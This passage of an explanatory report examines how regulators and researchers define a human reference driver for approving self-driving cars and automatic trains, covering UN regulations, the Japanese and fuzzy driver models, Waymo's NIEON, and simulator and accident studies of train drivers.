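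Supporters of "equivalent to" replied that the standard already exceeds average driving. They worried that a stricter one would burden developers and delay the benefits. One respondent suggested that very cautious self-driving cars might provoke nearby drivers to drive aggressively. Companies added that a higher standard would not match international rules, and that nobody had defined such a standard or found a way to measure it.

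The UK government accepted most of this second group's case. It also noted that many of the behaviours people suggested for a higher standard, such as adapting to circumstances, were ones they also suggested for careful and competent driving.

The argument about delay depends on which vehicles a stricter standard would keep off the road. Delaying vehicles that are safer than the drivers they would replace leads to avoidable deaths, though fewer, and possibly none, if those drivers are mostly sober professionals. The argument about definition is weaker, because the government's own call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. Assessors applying the lower standard can, however, draw on decades of court decisions and driving tests.

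### From crash statistics to behaviour

Some participants in the British consultations suggested a numerical standard. A fleet might have to crash a certain percentage less often than people, or perform as well as the safest few per cent of drivers. The government decided against including such a target for several reasons:

- Small early deployments will not produce enough data for a statistically significant result in the short to medium term.
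- Risk differs between types of road, and local figures may be too sparse to provide a benchmark.
- Official statistics may miss some collisions, and problems with data collection in some police forces have made regional comparisons unreliable.
- Crash totals arrive after the cars are on the road, whereas the transport secretary has to decide beforehand.

The government proposes to judge how the vehicle drives. When it asked the public what "careful and competent" driving meant, people mostly described behaviour. Participants in six workshops in three locations did the same, and found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. One suggested using the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

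The government took five themes from these answers: control of the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to conditions. The draft turns them into principles and adds others specific to self-driving cars, such as staying within the limits of the design, for a total of ten. One requires the vehicle to predict hazards as well as detect them, which gives an assessor grounds to object to the ADS that passed the van at 30 mph. Another requires it to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

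The tenth principle comes closest to defining the reference driver. If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data should sufficiently represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The locations and circumstances must also be comparable. This would prevent a company from relying solely on comparing an American fleet with average American drivers, but it does not specify how cautiously the reference driver approaches a parked van.

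Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a list of competencies for self-driving cars. They intend the list first for commercial pilot schemes.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, offers a more concrete reference. It is considering a method for assessing automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane without the driver. According to the UK government, RDW defines a careful and competent driver as someone proficient enough to qualify for examiner training at CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. A laboratory could recruit such people and measure their driving. However, they are probably much better than most drivers and would drive more carefully than usual during a test, so their results would be closer to those of an ideal driver than to everyday driving.

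Behavioural tests are useful because an authority can run them before anyone is hurt. The British government expects a fleet of vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers and to improve road safety overall. This inference from behaviour to safety is less secure for a learned system than for a person. A driving examiner sees less than an hour of driving, but can assume that a candidate who notices one pedestrian will also recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat. A neural network may handle every pedestrian in the test and still fail to recognise one in an unusual coat. As a later check, the Act requires the transport secretary to assess the fleet's performance every year.

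### The United Nations rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules. It adopted a parallel global technical regulation, now No. 26, the same month.

The two regulations take effect differently. Countries have six months from the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July to object to No. 185. It will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. An earlier UN News article, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, gave a wait of roughly one month, which the official notice contradicts. Each country that has signed the relevant agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the global technical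 regulation, according to the American road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026).

Regulation No. 185 uses the same reference driver as the British draft. The clause that the UK government quotes requires the ADS, "as a general concept", to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The system must also be free from unreasonable risk.

The phrase "as a general concept" makes the driver a guide for the safety argument without setting a test that every vehicle takes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria.

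American commenters with very different interests objected that this leaves too much undefined. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers, told NHTSA that the draft global regulation neither defined the baseline nor explained how a company would prove equivalence. It recommended measurable criteria based on traffic scenarios. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, accepted the hypothetical driver as a general concept but considered it insufficient without objective criteria. It also wanted independent experts or the regulator to check each company's safety case. In its December 2024 national survey, 68 per cent of American adults thought vehicle safety standards should be stricter for self-driving cars than for conventional ones, and 3 per cent thought they should be less strict.

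The fault-free driver reappears in the draft global regulation, which states that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation called this unachievable because of blocked sensors, the unpredictable behaviour of others and the physical limits of braking. The last two objections are weak, because a car doesn't ordinarily "cause" a collision that another person has made unavoidable. The objection about blocked sensors is stronger. A careful driver with a dirty windscreen would slow down or stop, but a sudden obstruction might leave neither a person nor a machine enough time to do so.

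Britain proposed guidance on the competent and careful driver in May 2026. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer can either compare the ADS with a reference driver, possibly one expressed in equations, or show that the ADS behaves as a competent and careful driver would. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a July revision lets manufacturers combine the two approaches and does not presume that either is better. The manufacturer must explain its choice and take account of national differences. The World Forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' timetable.

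This flexibility can lead to different verdicts on the same car. One manufacturer might start its reference driver at 30 mph, 15 metres from the child, and find that the ADS reduces the impact speed from 28 to 11 mph. Another might check whether the car slows down beside parked vans and find that it does not. Both would be applying the competent and careful standard, so the approval authority would have to notice that the first method ignored the car's main mistake, which was failing to slow down beside the vans.

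### Judging one crash at a time

The average driver is a reference for a whole fleet. For individual crashes, *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) proposes comparing the vehicle with an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver". After each loss that an automated vehicle has caused, a court would consider what that driver would have done in the same situation. The vehicle's performance would create liability if and only if it did less to reduce the risk than that driver would have done.

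Suppose human drivers would have killed ten people over a certain number of miles, and a self-driving fleet kills four. Compared with the average human driver, the fleet has reduced deaths by 60 per cent. But if a reasonable driver would have avoided three of the four fatal crashes, then under Koopman and Widen's test there is liability for those three, despite the reduction in total deaths. Similarly, in court, thirty years of safe driving does not excuse a driver from liability for running over a pedestrian while texting.

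Koopman and Widen accept fleet totals as a measure of driving automation's long-term success. They consider the totals weak support for near-term deployment decisions, and they object that a lower total can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable people. A crash-by-crash test also works well for errors peculiar to machines, such as failing to detect people in one type of clothing. Those crashes may be too few to affect the fleet's average, but a court could easily decide that an attentive human driver would have seen the pedestrian.

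The test can be lenient in other cases, because it excuses a crash that no reasonable person could have avoided, even if a better sensor or a software update would have prevented it. It can also be uncertain, because a court has to reconstruct what an imaginary driver would have done. If that driver would have passed the van at 20 mph, the ADS falls short and liability follows. If the driver would have passed at 25 mph, the answer is less clear, because the ADS failed to slow down as a person would have, yet hit the child less hard.

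Koopman and Widen argue that the prospect of liability encourages developers to keep reducing negligent driving by their systems. A company that expects to pay for each avoidable crash has a reason to make its cars slow down beside parked vans, whatever its overall safety record. But a court applies the test only after someone has suffered a loss, so a regulator deciding whether to allow the first cars onto the road still needs a standard it can check in advance.

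## Turning the reference driver into a calculation

Before a self-driving car goes on sale, an approval authority needs to know what a competent and careful driver would do in thousands of simulated conflicts. Engineers therefore represent this driver with a reference-driver model, a set of equations that predicts when the driver would notice a danger, how long they would take to react and how hard they would brake.

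*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) includes two such models. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. These systems must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the models help determine which collisions are preventable. A tester takes the positions and speeds of the cars in a conflict and has the model drive in place of the ADS. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable and an ADS that crashes in the same conflict fails, but the ADS is excused if the model crashes too.

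The regulation applies this method when another car cuts in, when the car in front changes lane and reveals a slower vehicle, and when the car in front brakes suddenly. Under the regulation, the models are guidance, and an ADS is expected to avoid some crashes that a human driver could not.

### The two driver models

Japan proposed the model that the regulation calls performance model 1. In a cut-in, it works through these steps:

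1. **Risk perception.** Cars normally wander a little within their lane, so the model ignores a car in the next lane until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of that lane. The driver then takes 0.4 s to recognise a cut-in.
2. **Reaction delay.** Another 0.75 s pass before the car starts to slow, so braking starts 1.15 s after the other car crosses the 0.375 m threshold.
3. **Danger check.** The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 s. Time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the closing speed, or how long they would take to touch if neither changed speed.
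4. **Braking.** Deceleration builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The regulation also lists a stronger 0.85 g for after the cars fully overlap.

The model cannot steer to avoid a collision. The regulation contains no rationale for these values, although the Japanese car makers' association has published some background.

Performance model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It has no fixed threshold for sideways movement. It estimates how soon the other car will enter its own car's path at the current sideways speed, and how long its own car needs to get completely past. It counts the situation as a risk if the other car will arrive before its own car is clear, or within 0.1 s afterwards.

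The fuzzy model then calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score measures whether the driver could stop in time if the car in front braked hard, at 7 m/s². The critical score measures whether the driver could avoid a collision if the car in front kept its speed. Each score is 0 if comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would be enough, and 1 if even the model's maximum of 6 m/s² would not. If only the proactive score is above 0, the driver brakes gently, at 4 m/s² multiplied by the score. Once the critical score rises above 0, the formula is

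braking = 4 + 2 × critical score (in m/s²)

The reaction delay is again 0.75 s, and braking builds up at the same rate as in the Japanese model, so deceleration takes about 0.47 s to reach 6 m/s².

### One cut-in worked through

The regulation also has a separate cut-in condition, which is binding. The ADS must avoid a collision if

time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to collision is taken when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The condition applies only if this slower car keeps a constant forward speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s by then.

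*Safety assurance of automated driving systems. Raising the level of ambition* (Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi, Joint Research Centre, 2020) interprets this formula as a simple driver who waits 0.35 s and then immediately brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 3.5 m during the delay and 8.3 m during braking. The total is 11.8 m, or a time to collision of 1.18 s. If the initial gap is larger than that, the ADS must avoid the crash.

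To compare this with the driver models, suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide and both cars are 1.9 m wide and start in the middle of their lanes. The other car moves sideways at a steady 1 m/s. Ignoring the width of the paint, its tyre is 0.3 m over the marking after 1.1 s.

The Japanese model's driver starts to react when the car has moved 0.375 m, at 0.375 s, and brakes 1.15 s later, at 1.525 s. This is 0.425 s after the tyre reaches the measuring point, and in that time the gap shrinks by 4.25 m. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 5.5 m and the closing speed falls to 7.7 m/s. Full braking takes another 3.9 m. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 13.7 m, or 1.37 s, at the measuring point.

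The fuzzy model reacts to the first sideways movement. It brakes after 0.75 s, which is 0.35 s before the tyre reaches the measuring point, and needs a gap of about 7 m.

| Method | Braking starts | Gap needed at the measuring point |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in condition | 0.35 s after the measuring point | 11.8 m |
| Japanese model | 0.43 s after | 13.7 m |
| Fuzzy model | 0.35 s before | About 7 m |

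If the gap is 13 m, the cut-in condition requires the ADS to avoid a crash that the driver in the Japanese model would not avoid. Of the 1.9 m difference between the two methods, about 0.8 m comes from that driver braking later and 1.1 m from the time the braking takes to build up. The driver eventually brakes harder, but at this closing speed that does not make up for the slow start.

The condition's 0.35 s delay may seem too short for a human driver because it excludes the 0.72 s for which the other car must already have been moving visibly. Adding the two gives 1.07 s, close to the Japanese model's 1.15 s.

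The choice of driver model matters more. At a gap of 10 m, the crash is unpreventable under the Japanese model but preventable under the fuzzy model. The regulation accepts either model as guidance on what the same competent and careful driver could do.

The results also depend on how quickly the other car moves sideways. The Japanese model needs only 10.6 m at 0.7 m/s but about 16 m at 1.5 m/s, because the other car covers more of the distance during the fixed delay. The cut-in condition stays at 11.8 m at both speeds.

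Ciuffo and colleagues simulated cut-ins at 60 km/h and a closing speed of 50 km/h. They found the Japanese model and the cut-in condition roughly equivalent, though fewer crashes counted as preventable under the Japanese model. Considerably more counted as preventable under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of rules for keeping safe distances. The researchers proposed excusing an ADS only if both the human model and a model based on available technology would crash. An ADS that could do better than a human would then not be excused because of human limits, though the authority would still have to decide what performance to expect from the technology.

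Real cars do not move sideways at a perfectly steady speed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) points out that the regulation describes its three conflicts in a particular simplified form, with no examination of that choice. The paper compares how the driver models perform in recorded traffic and in simplified versions of the same events. A tester has to make this comparison too, because a simplification that changes when the model brakes can also change whether the ADS passes.

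### Testing the models against real drivers

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested whether the regulation's models behave like competent and careful drivers. They used 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers. In each, another car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time.

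The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars from video. They removed the volunteer's braking, kept the car at a constant speed from that moment, and used each model to determine when the car would brake. They also ran every event with no braking, which produced 24 crashes. The other 14 events ended without contact even then, so they can't be used to test whether a model prevents crashes.

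| Result | Japanese model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the volunteer (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The Japanese model braked later than the volunteer in 27 of the 34 events. All three of its crashes involved a car that moved sideways relatively fast, the situation that required the largest gap in the worked example. The model uses only the other car's position, so a slow drift and a sudden swerve trigger the same response with the same delay. Real drivers react faster when the situation is more urgent. Most of the volunteers (63 per cent) braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, but the Japanese model did so in only 35 per cent of events.

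The fuzzy model had the opposite problem. In five events, it braked more than 2 s before the volunteer, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. Its developers had already tested both models on everyday German motorway traffic in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* and found, according to Olleja and colleagues, that the fuzzy model often braked for cars that never left their lane.

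The volunteers' record is perfect partly because the researchers studied only near-crashes. Including crashes would probably have made little difference, since only three of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. The researchers also left out events in which the driver was distracted or steered away. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and younger drivers tend to be slower to spot hazards. Olleja and colleagues believe the sample is closer to average drivers, or even to less safe ones, than to competent and careful drivers. If so, a model of a careful driver should have braked earlier than most of these people, but the Japanese model usually braked later.

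This is a serious fault in a safety baseline. If an authority relied on the Japanese model, it would label three crashes unpreventable even though ordinary people avoided them, and an ADS could have the same crashes and pass.

The fuzzy model's early braking is harder to judge. Because of it, the model may class a crash as preventable when no human could have avoided it, which would hold the ADS to a stricter standard than the competent and careful driver. Olleja and colleagues also worry that an ADS that brakes this early would annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind. But the regulation uses the model to decide which crashes the ADS must avoid, and the ADS does not have to copy the model's braking. A manufacturer could meet the stricter target with faster reactions instead.

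The study, published in a journal in 2025, covers only one of the regulation's three conflicts, and its 38 events are too few to estimate how often either model would crash in traffic. They do show that the Japanese model can fail where ordinary drivers succeed. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), the lead author's doctoral thesis, again concludes that the models do not perform like competent and careful drivers. It also describes a definition of the start of a lane change that uses sideways speed as well as position, which could help a model recognise a sudden swerve sooner.

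Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) extended one of the regulation's models so that it could change lane to avoid a crash. This made the benchmark more demanding, especially when one car was approaching another at a much higher speed. If the next lane is empty, changing lane may avoid a crash that braking alone cannot prevent. An ADS that failed to use that space can therefore be wrongly excused if it is compared with a model that only brakes.

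### Waymo's NIEON model

Waymo's NIEON, the unimpaired driver who always watches the conflict, has no single fixed reaction time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo fitted the model to data on human drivers whose eyes were on the road when a conflict arose. The fit is a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is roughly how long the signs of a conflict take to build up. The signs build up quickly when a car swerves suddenly, so the predicted response is fast, but a driver takes longer to realise something is wrong when a car drifts slowly out of its lane. With an invented intercept of 0.5 s and slope of 0.6, a ramp-up time of 0.5 s gives a response time of 0.8 s, and a ramp-up time of 2 s gives 1.7 s. The Japanese model lacks this sensitivity to urgency.

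Waymo can make the test stricter or more lenient by changing the intercept, which has much the same effect as choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers. Lowering it by 0.2 s would give NIEON another 2 m of braking distance at a closing speed of 10 m/s. Waymo says it bases the setting on the minimum level of risk it considers acceptable. An outside assessor would need to know the intercept and the reasons for it, because the meaning of "better than NIEON" depends on the setting.

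Waymo had already simulated its software in real fatal crashes. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) put the simulated Waymo car in the place of each driver involved. The car prevented every fatal collision, without any urgent manoeuvre, when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and an estimated 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

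A later study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), added NIEON as a comparison. The study was circulating by 2022, and the engineering society SAE published it in April 2026. In 16 simulated conflicts, the Waymo software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON by 84 per cent. NIEON avoided ten crashes, made five less severe and failed to mitigate one. The Waymo software had the lower injury risk in every event.

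These results are now mainly of historical interest because the study predates Waymo's current software. The sample of sixteen conflicts is also small, and Waymo employees wrote the software, the reference model and the paper. Still, the study shows that an attentive human could have prevented much of the harm in these crashes, so a comparison with the drivers actually involved would have been much easier to pass.

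### Why reacting well is not enough

In the 2021 reconstructions, the Waymo car did better when it replaced the driver who started the conflict than when it had to respond to one. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun, and a model that only reacts measures only the second ability.

Suppose an ADS is driving a car on a motorway and catching up with a lorry in the next lane. A driver behind the lorry is likely to pull out, but the ADS keeps its speed. The other driver pulls out, and at the measuring point the gap is 10 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s. The time to collision is 1 s, below the required 1.18 s, so a crash would be excused under the cut-in condition. A careful driver might have slowed by 3 m/s when the lorry came into view. That would have reduced the closing speed to 7 m/s and probably left a gap of more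 than 10 m. At 7 m/s, the ADS is required to avoid a crash at any gap above 6.5 m.

The Japanese model would also class the crash as unpreventable. Its driver starts at the same speed and position as the ADS and so inherits the ADS's earlier mistake, as the ideal driver did beside the parked van. The model can therefore class a preventable crash as unpreventable if the ADS approached the danger too fast.

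The fuzzy model predicts where the other car is going, so it can brake gently before the situation becomes critical. But it can do this only once the other car has started to move sideways. A careful driver who sees the slow lorry can expect the lane change before then.

The United Nations regulation also has rules about anticipation. At 60 km/h, a car must normally stay at least 1.6 s, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle in front, which leaves room if that vehicle brakes. For cut-ins, the regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" but doesn't specify how early or how much the car should slow, so an assessor has to judge this separately from the crash calculation.

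A model of the whole drive could include the approach to an emergency as well as the emergency itself. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises the Japanese model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for concentrating on safety and leaving out other aspects of how the car drives. It proposes a "driver foundation model", based on a large collection of real human driving in the intended operating domain. Such a model could learn from ordinary traffic to slow down near lorries, but it could also learn to follow too closely, so its developers would have to decide which drivers count as careful. The reference driver would then itself be a learned component, and an authority would need evidence that it behaves like a careful driver in rare conflicts for which there is little human data.

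## Measuring the person being replaced: train drivers and obstacles

Researchers tested the motorway driver models on video of real near-crashes, but they had no similar record of train drivers avoiding obstacles. Railways log collisions, but they usually don't record cases where a driver sees a fallen tree and stops in time, as Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) note in *Analysing Railway Accidents*. An operator may know that its trains hit 50 obstacles last year without knowing whether drivers faced 55 or 5,000.

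The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF) therefore commissioned a measurement project, ATO-Sense, which ran from January 2021 to October 2023 (ATO stands for automatic train operation). The German Aerospace Center (DLR) was one of the partners. According to its project page, *ATO-Sense*, the project aimed to develop a model that predicts how well drivers see in different situations, as a basis for requirements on automatic trains.

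### The simulator experiments

The partners ran the experiment in two simulators, with 18 qualified drivers at the Technical University of Berlin and 25 at DLR. Each driver made three simulated journeys. Occasionally a coloured cube appeared 800 m ahead, on the track or within 3 m of its centre, and the driver sounded the horn on seeing it. The reaction time is the time between the cube's appearance and the horn. The researchers used cubes to spare drivers the sight of a person on the track.

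They varied four things:

- **Speed:** 40, 100 or 160 km/h.
- **Size:** cubes of 90 or 180 cm, roughly the heights of a child and an adult.
- **Contrast:** the orange of a safety vest, or a brown that stood out about half as much.
- **Train protection:** PZB, the German system that checks the train at certain points along the line; ETCS, the European system, here with signals shown in the cab; or driving on sight, at up to 40 km/h, with no signal to guarantee a clear track.

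The public dataset, DZSF's *Train Driver Performance Measurements in Simulator from ATO-Sense Project (ATOSenseData)* (2025), contains 287 responses from Berlin and 424 from DLR. *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed 690 responses from the two simulators. Average reaction times ranged from 1.14 s to 15.73 s, depending on the conditions. Apparent size had the largest effect, and drivers took about four times as long to react to the cubes that looked smallest as to those that looked largest. Low contrast increased reaction times by 25 per cent. Reactions took 136 per cent longer at 40 km/h than at 100 km/h, and 29 per cent less time at 160 km/h than at 100 km/h. One likely reason is that an object grows faster in the driver's view at higher speeds.

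Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues (2023), in *When Something Is in the Way*, compared the DLR drivers with 70 people who were not train drivers and who watched videos from the same simulator online.

| Condition | Train drivers, median reaction time | Online viewers, median reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Large cube | 1.45 s | 1.53 s |
| Small cube | 4.91 s | 4.33 s |
| 40 km/h | 8.08 s | 4.22 s |
| 100 km/h | 2.29 s | 2.51 s |
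| 160 km/h | 1.77 s | 1.62 s |

The untrained viewers did about as well as the professionals, and at 40 km/h they reacted much faster, perhaps because they didn't have to drive. The drivers' years of experience hardly correlated with their reaction times. The task therefore seems to measure eyesight and attention more than professional skill.

The results for train protection are hard to interpret. In the combined analysis, drivers reacted 47 per cent faster when driving on sight than with PZB. But they always drove on sight last, and at DLR they saw only large cubes on that journey. Cogan and Milius (2024) analysed the Berlin data alone in *Train Driver Visual Performance* and found no significant difference. ETCS and PZB did not differ significantly in the combined analysis either, but the two systems ran on different simulated routes and most of the drivers barely knew ETCS.

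The two simulators also showed the same cube at different apparent sizes. A real 180 cm object seen from 800 m spans about 7.7 arcminutes of the driver's view (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The large cube spanned 7.56 arcminutes in Berlin, close to the real size, but 13.43 at DLR, as if the object were about 460 m away. Cogan and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated the effect of size, but an authority that used the DLR times directly as a target would overestimate how well drivers see.

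### What the simulators leave out

The drivers knew that cubes would appear, and the cubes appeared far more often than obstacles do on a real line. The researchers had also told them that there was no risk of collision and no need to change how they drove, so the times don't include deciding what to do. On a real journey, a driver who sees someone near the track may brake, sound the horn or do nothing. The routes took about half an hour or less, but Cogan and colleagues mention a real shift of seven hours. Nobody called the drivers on the radio, and every cube stood still, in clear view, on straight and nearly level track.

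Most of these conditions help the driver, but unfamiliar routes put the driver at a disadvantage, because drivers who know a line know where to look, for instance at level crossings.

The published results also don't include a count of missed cubes. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving one from the raw data or running more experiments. In Berlin, 18 drivers passed 17 cubes each, which should have produced 306 responses, but the cleaned dataset has 287. Cogan and Milius removed five because the train was at the wrong speed. The other 14 are more likely to be lost recordings than missed cubes. Drivers should mostly miss cubes that are hard to see, but at 40 km/h the Berlin data contain 34 responses to the small brown cube and only 30 to the large orange one. Alert drivers therefore probably missed very few cubes.

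The drivers' false alarm rate is also unpublished. Wasle and colleagues excluded button presses made when no cube was visible. Without a false alarm rate for the drivers, a detector could match their reaction times by stopping the train for shadows, and the comparison would not show whether it raised more false alarms than they did.

### Four measures of the same driver

Railway standards already use human error probability, the share of occasions on which a person gets a task wrong. A driver who overlooks three obstacles in a thousand has a human error probability of 0.003. Tagiew and Balaji compare human error probability with three continuous measures: reaction time, distance to the obstacle at detection, and time to arrival, or how long the train would take to reach the obstacle at its current speed.

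Each measure has a drawback. Calculating human error probability requires a count of every obstacle the driver faced. Distance is not very informative when an obstacle appears suddenly close to the train. Time to arrival depends heavily on speed. Measuring reaction time requires knowing when the obstacle first became visible, which a simulator records exactly but is difficult to determine on a real line.

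The choice can reverse a ranking. The table below starts from the Berlin drivers' average reaction times to the small brown cube. The other columns follow from the speed and the 800 m starting distance. The stopping distance assumes, for illustration, that the emergency brakes take effect at once and slow the train by 1 metre per second every second.

| Speed | Reaction time | Distance at detection | Time to arrival | Stopping distance |
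|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, PZB | 11.05 s | 677 m | 61 s | 62 m |
| 100 km/h, PZB | 7.77 s | 584 m | 21 s | 386 m |
| 160 km/h, ETCS | 4.78 s | 588 m | 13 s | 988 m |

Drivers did best at 160 km/h and worst at 40 km/h when measured by reaction time. The order is reversed when they are measured by time to arrival, and they also did best on the slowest train when measured by distance. In the DLR results for the small brown cube, however, the distances at detection were 625, 668 and 697 m from the slowest train to the fastest, so distance gives the same order as reaction time and only time to arrival reverses it.

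None of the three measures alone shows whether the train can stop. The Berlin driver has more than 600 m to spare at 40 km/h and about 200 m at 100 km/h. At 160 km/h the train hits the cube, although the driver reacted fastest at this speed. A requirement that a detector react "at least as fast as a driver" would therefore be strictest at 160 km/h, where a faster reaction to an object 800 m away cannot prevent the collision.

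Averages also hide the slow reactions, which are the dangerous ones. Cogan and Milius fitted a curve to the Berlin data that gives the probability that a driver has not yet reacted after t seconds:

probability = exp(−(t ÷ s)^1.85)

For orange cubes at 100 km/h with PZB, s is 6.32 s for the large cube and about 9.4 s for the small one. After 10 seconds, about 10 per cent of drivers would not yet have reacted to the large cube and 33 per cent to the small one. With the brakes assumed above, a driver at 100 km/h has 14.9 s to react before stopping in time becomes impossible. The curve puts the probability of reacting too late at about 0.8 per cent for the large cube and 10 per cent for the small one.

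This turns a reaction time into a human error probability for the task of stopping before the obstacle. The result depends on the brakes, on how far ahead the object becomes visible, and on the shape of the reaction-time distribution where there are few observations. Tagiew and Balaji warn against assuming that these data follow the commonly used log-normal distribution.

### Records, trials, simulators and expert estimates

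Tagiew and Balaji consider safety records the most realistic source of human performance data, though operators rarely publish them. They rank simulators and field trials lower, because obstacles are much more common in an experiment than in service. They rank human reliability analysis lowest. In this method, experts estimate error probabilities from the type of task and the conditions. The ATO-Risk final report includes a table of such estimates for obstacle detection.

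The sources differ widely on how far a driver can see. In one German field trial that Tagiew and Balaji cite, observers detected a person at a median of 240 m by day, or 400 m if the person wore a safety jacket. At night both figures fell below 60 m. In a Russian trial in very clear air, the average was 323 m for an adult-sized target and 186 m for a child-sized one. The Berlin drivers reacted to the small brown cube at distances of almost 600 m or more, although it was smaller than the Russian child-sized target. The comparison is rough because the objects and backgrounds differed, but it suggests that the simulator made detection considerably easier.

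Japanese accident statistics give much shorter distances, with medians of 60 m for trees and 30 m for fallen rocks. Drivers who see a rock early enough to stop don't have an accident, so accident records mostly contain the late sightings. A baseline taken from these figures would be far too lenient, even though the figures come from real service. An authority would do better to use several sources and consider whether the distances from each are likely to be too long or too short.

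### How many collisions drivers avoid

Lahneche and colleagues found a way to estimate the missing number, which is how many obstacles trains did not hit. They work at the Compiègne University of Technology in France and at Futurail, a Munich company that develops driverless trains and would benefit from a modest human baseline. An unnamed European operator gave them its accident records for one region from January 2022 to January 2024. Of the 921 accidents, 611 had a usable time and location. Wild animals, people on the track and trees were the most common categories.

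The method rests on two assumptions. A driver can never stop in time at night or in a curve, so every obstacle there becomes a recorded accident. And obstacles are equally common, for the distance trains run, in good and poor visibility. The accident rate in poor visibility then equals the rate at which obstacles occur, and any lower rate in good visibility is the driver's doing:

share avoided = 1 − (accident rate in good visibility ÷ accident rate in poor visibility)

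Trains ran 41.55 per cent of their distance by day on straight track, which counts as good visibility, but only 33.72 per cent of the accidents happened there. The remaining 58.45 per cent of the distance had 66.28 per cent of the accidents. So

1 − (33.72 ÷ 41.55) ÷ (66.28 ÷ 58.45) = 0.284

Drivers therefore avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility, or 16 to 40 per cent allowing for sampling error. Assuming they avoid none in other conditions, they avoid about 12 per cent overall.

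Both percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If obstacles were 20 per cent more common in poor visibility, perhaps because deer move about at night, the 28 per cent would fall to 14. If they were 20 per cent less common in poor visibility, it would rise to 43.

The assumption about curves probably makes drivers look worse than they are. Lahneche and colleagues set the threshold for a curve at a radius of 10 km, which is a very gentle bend. Even with trees 3 m from the middle of the track, a driver in such a bend can see nearly 500 m ahead, which is enough distance to stop a train travelling at 100 km/h. If drivers do avoid some collisions in curves, obstacles are more common than the method assumes, and both percentages are too low. The list also contains events that no braking could prevent, such as stones thrown at the train.

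The study did not account for line speed, and Lahneche and colleagues say that their assumptions still need validation. The broad finding that drivers fail to prevent most collisions with obstacles is more believable than the exact percentages.

### An easy target that hides good and bad detectors

Alert drivers in a simulator noticed nearly every cube, yet real drivers seem to avoid only about one collision in eight. Both can be true because a driver can see a person clearly but too late to stop. With the braking performance assumed earlier and no delay, a driver who sees a person 240 m away can stop in time only from about 79 km/h or less. At night, headlights show obstacles only 100 to 150 m ahead, according to Lahneche and colleagues.

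If the baseline is the share of collisions avoided, a developer has to match a driver who prevents about 12 per cent of them. That could be easy, and it would reveal little about the detector. On a fast line, a train with a good detector and a train with a poor one of the same 800 m range would both hit almost everything, because neither could stop in time. The poor detector would look equal to the driver only because the train's braking distance limits both.

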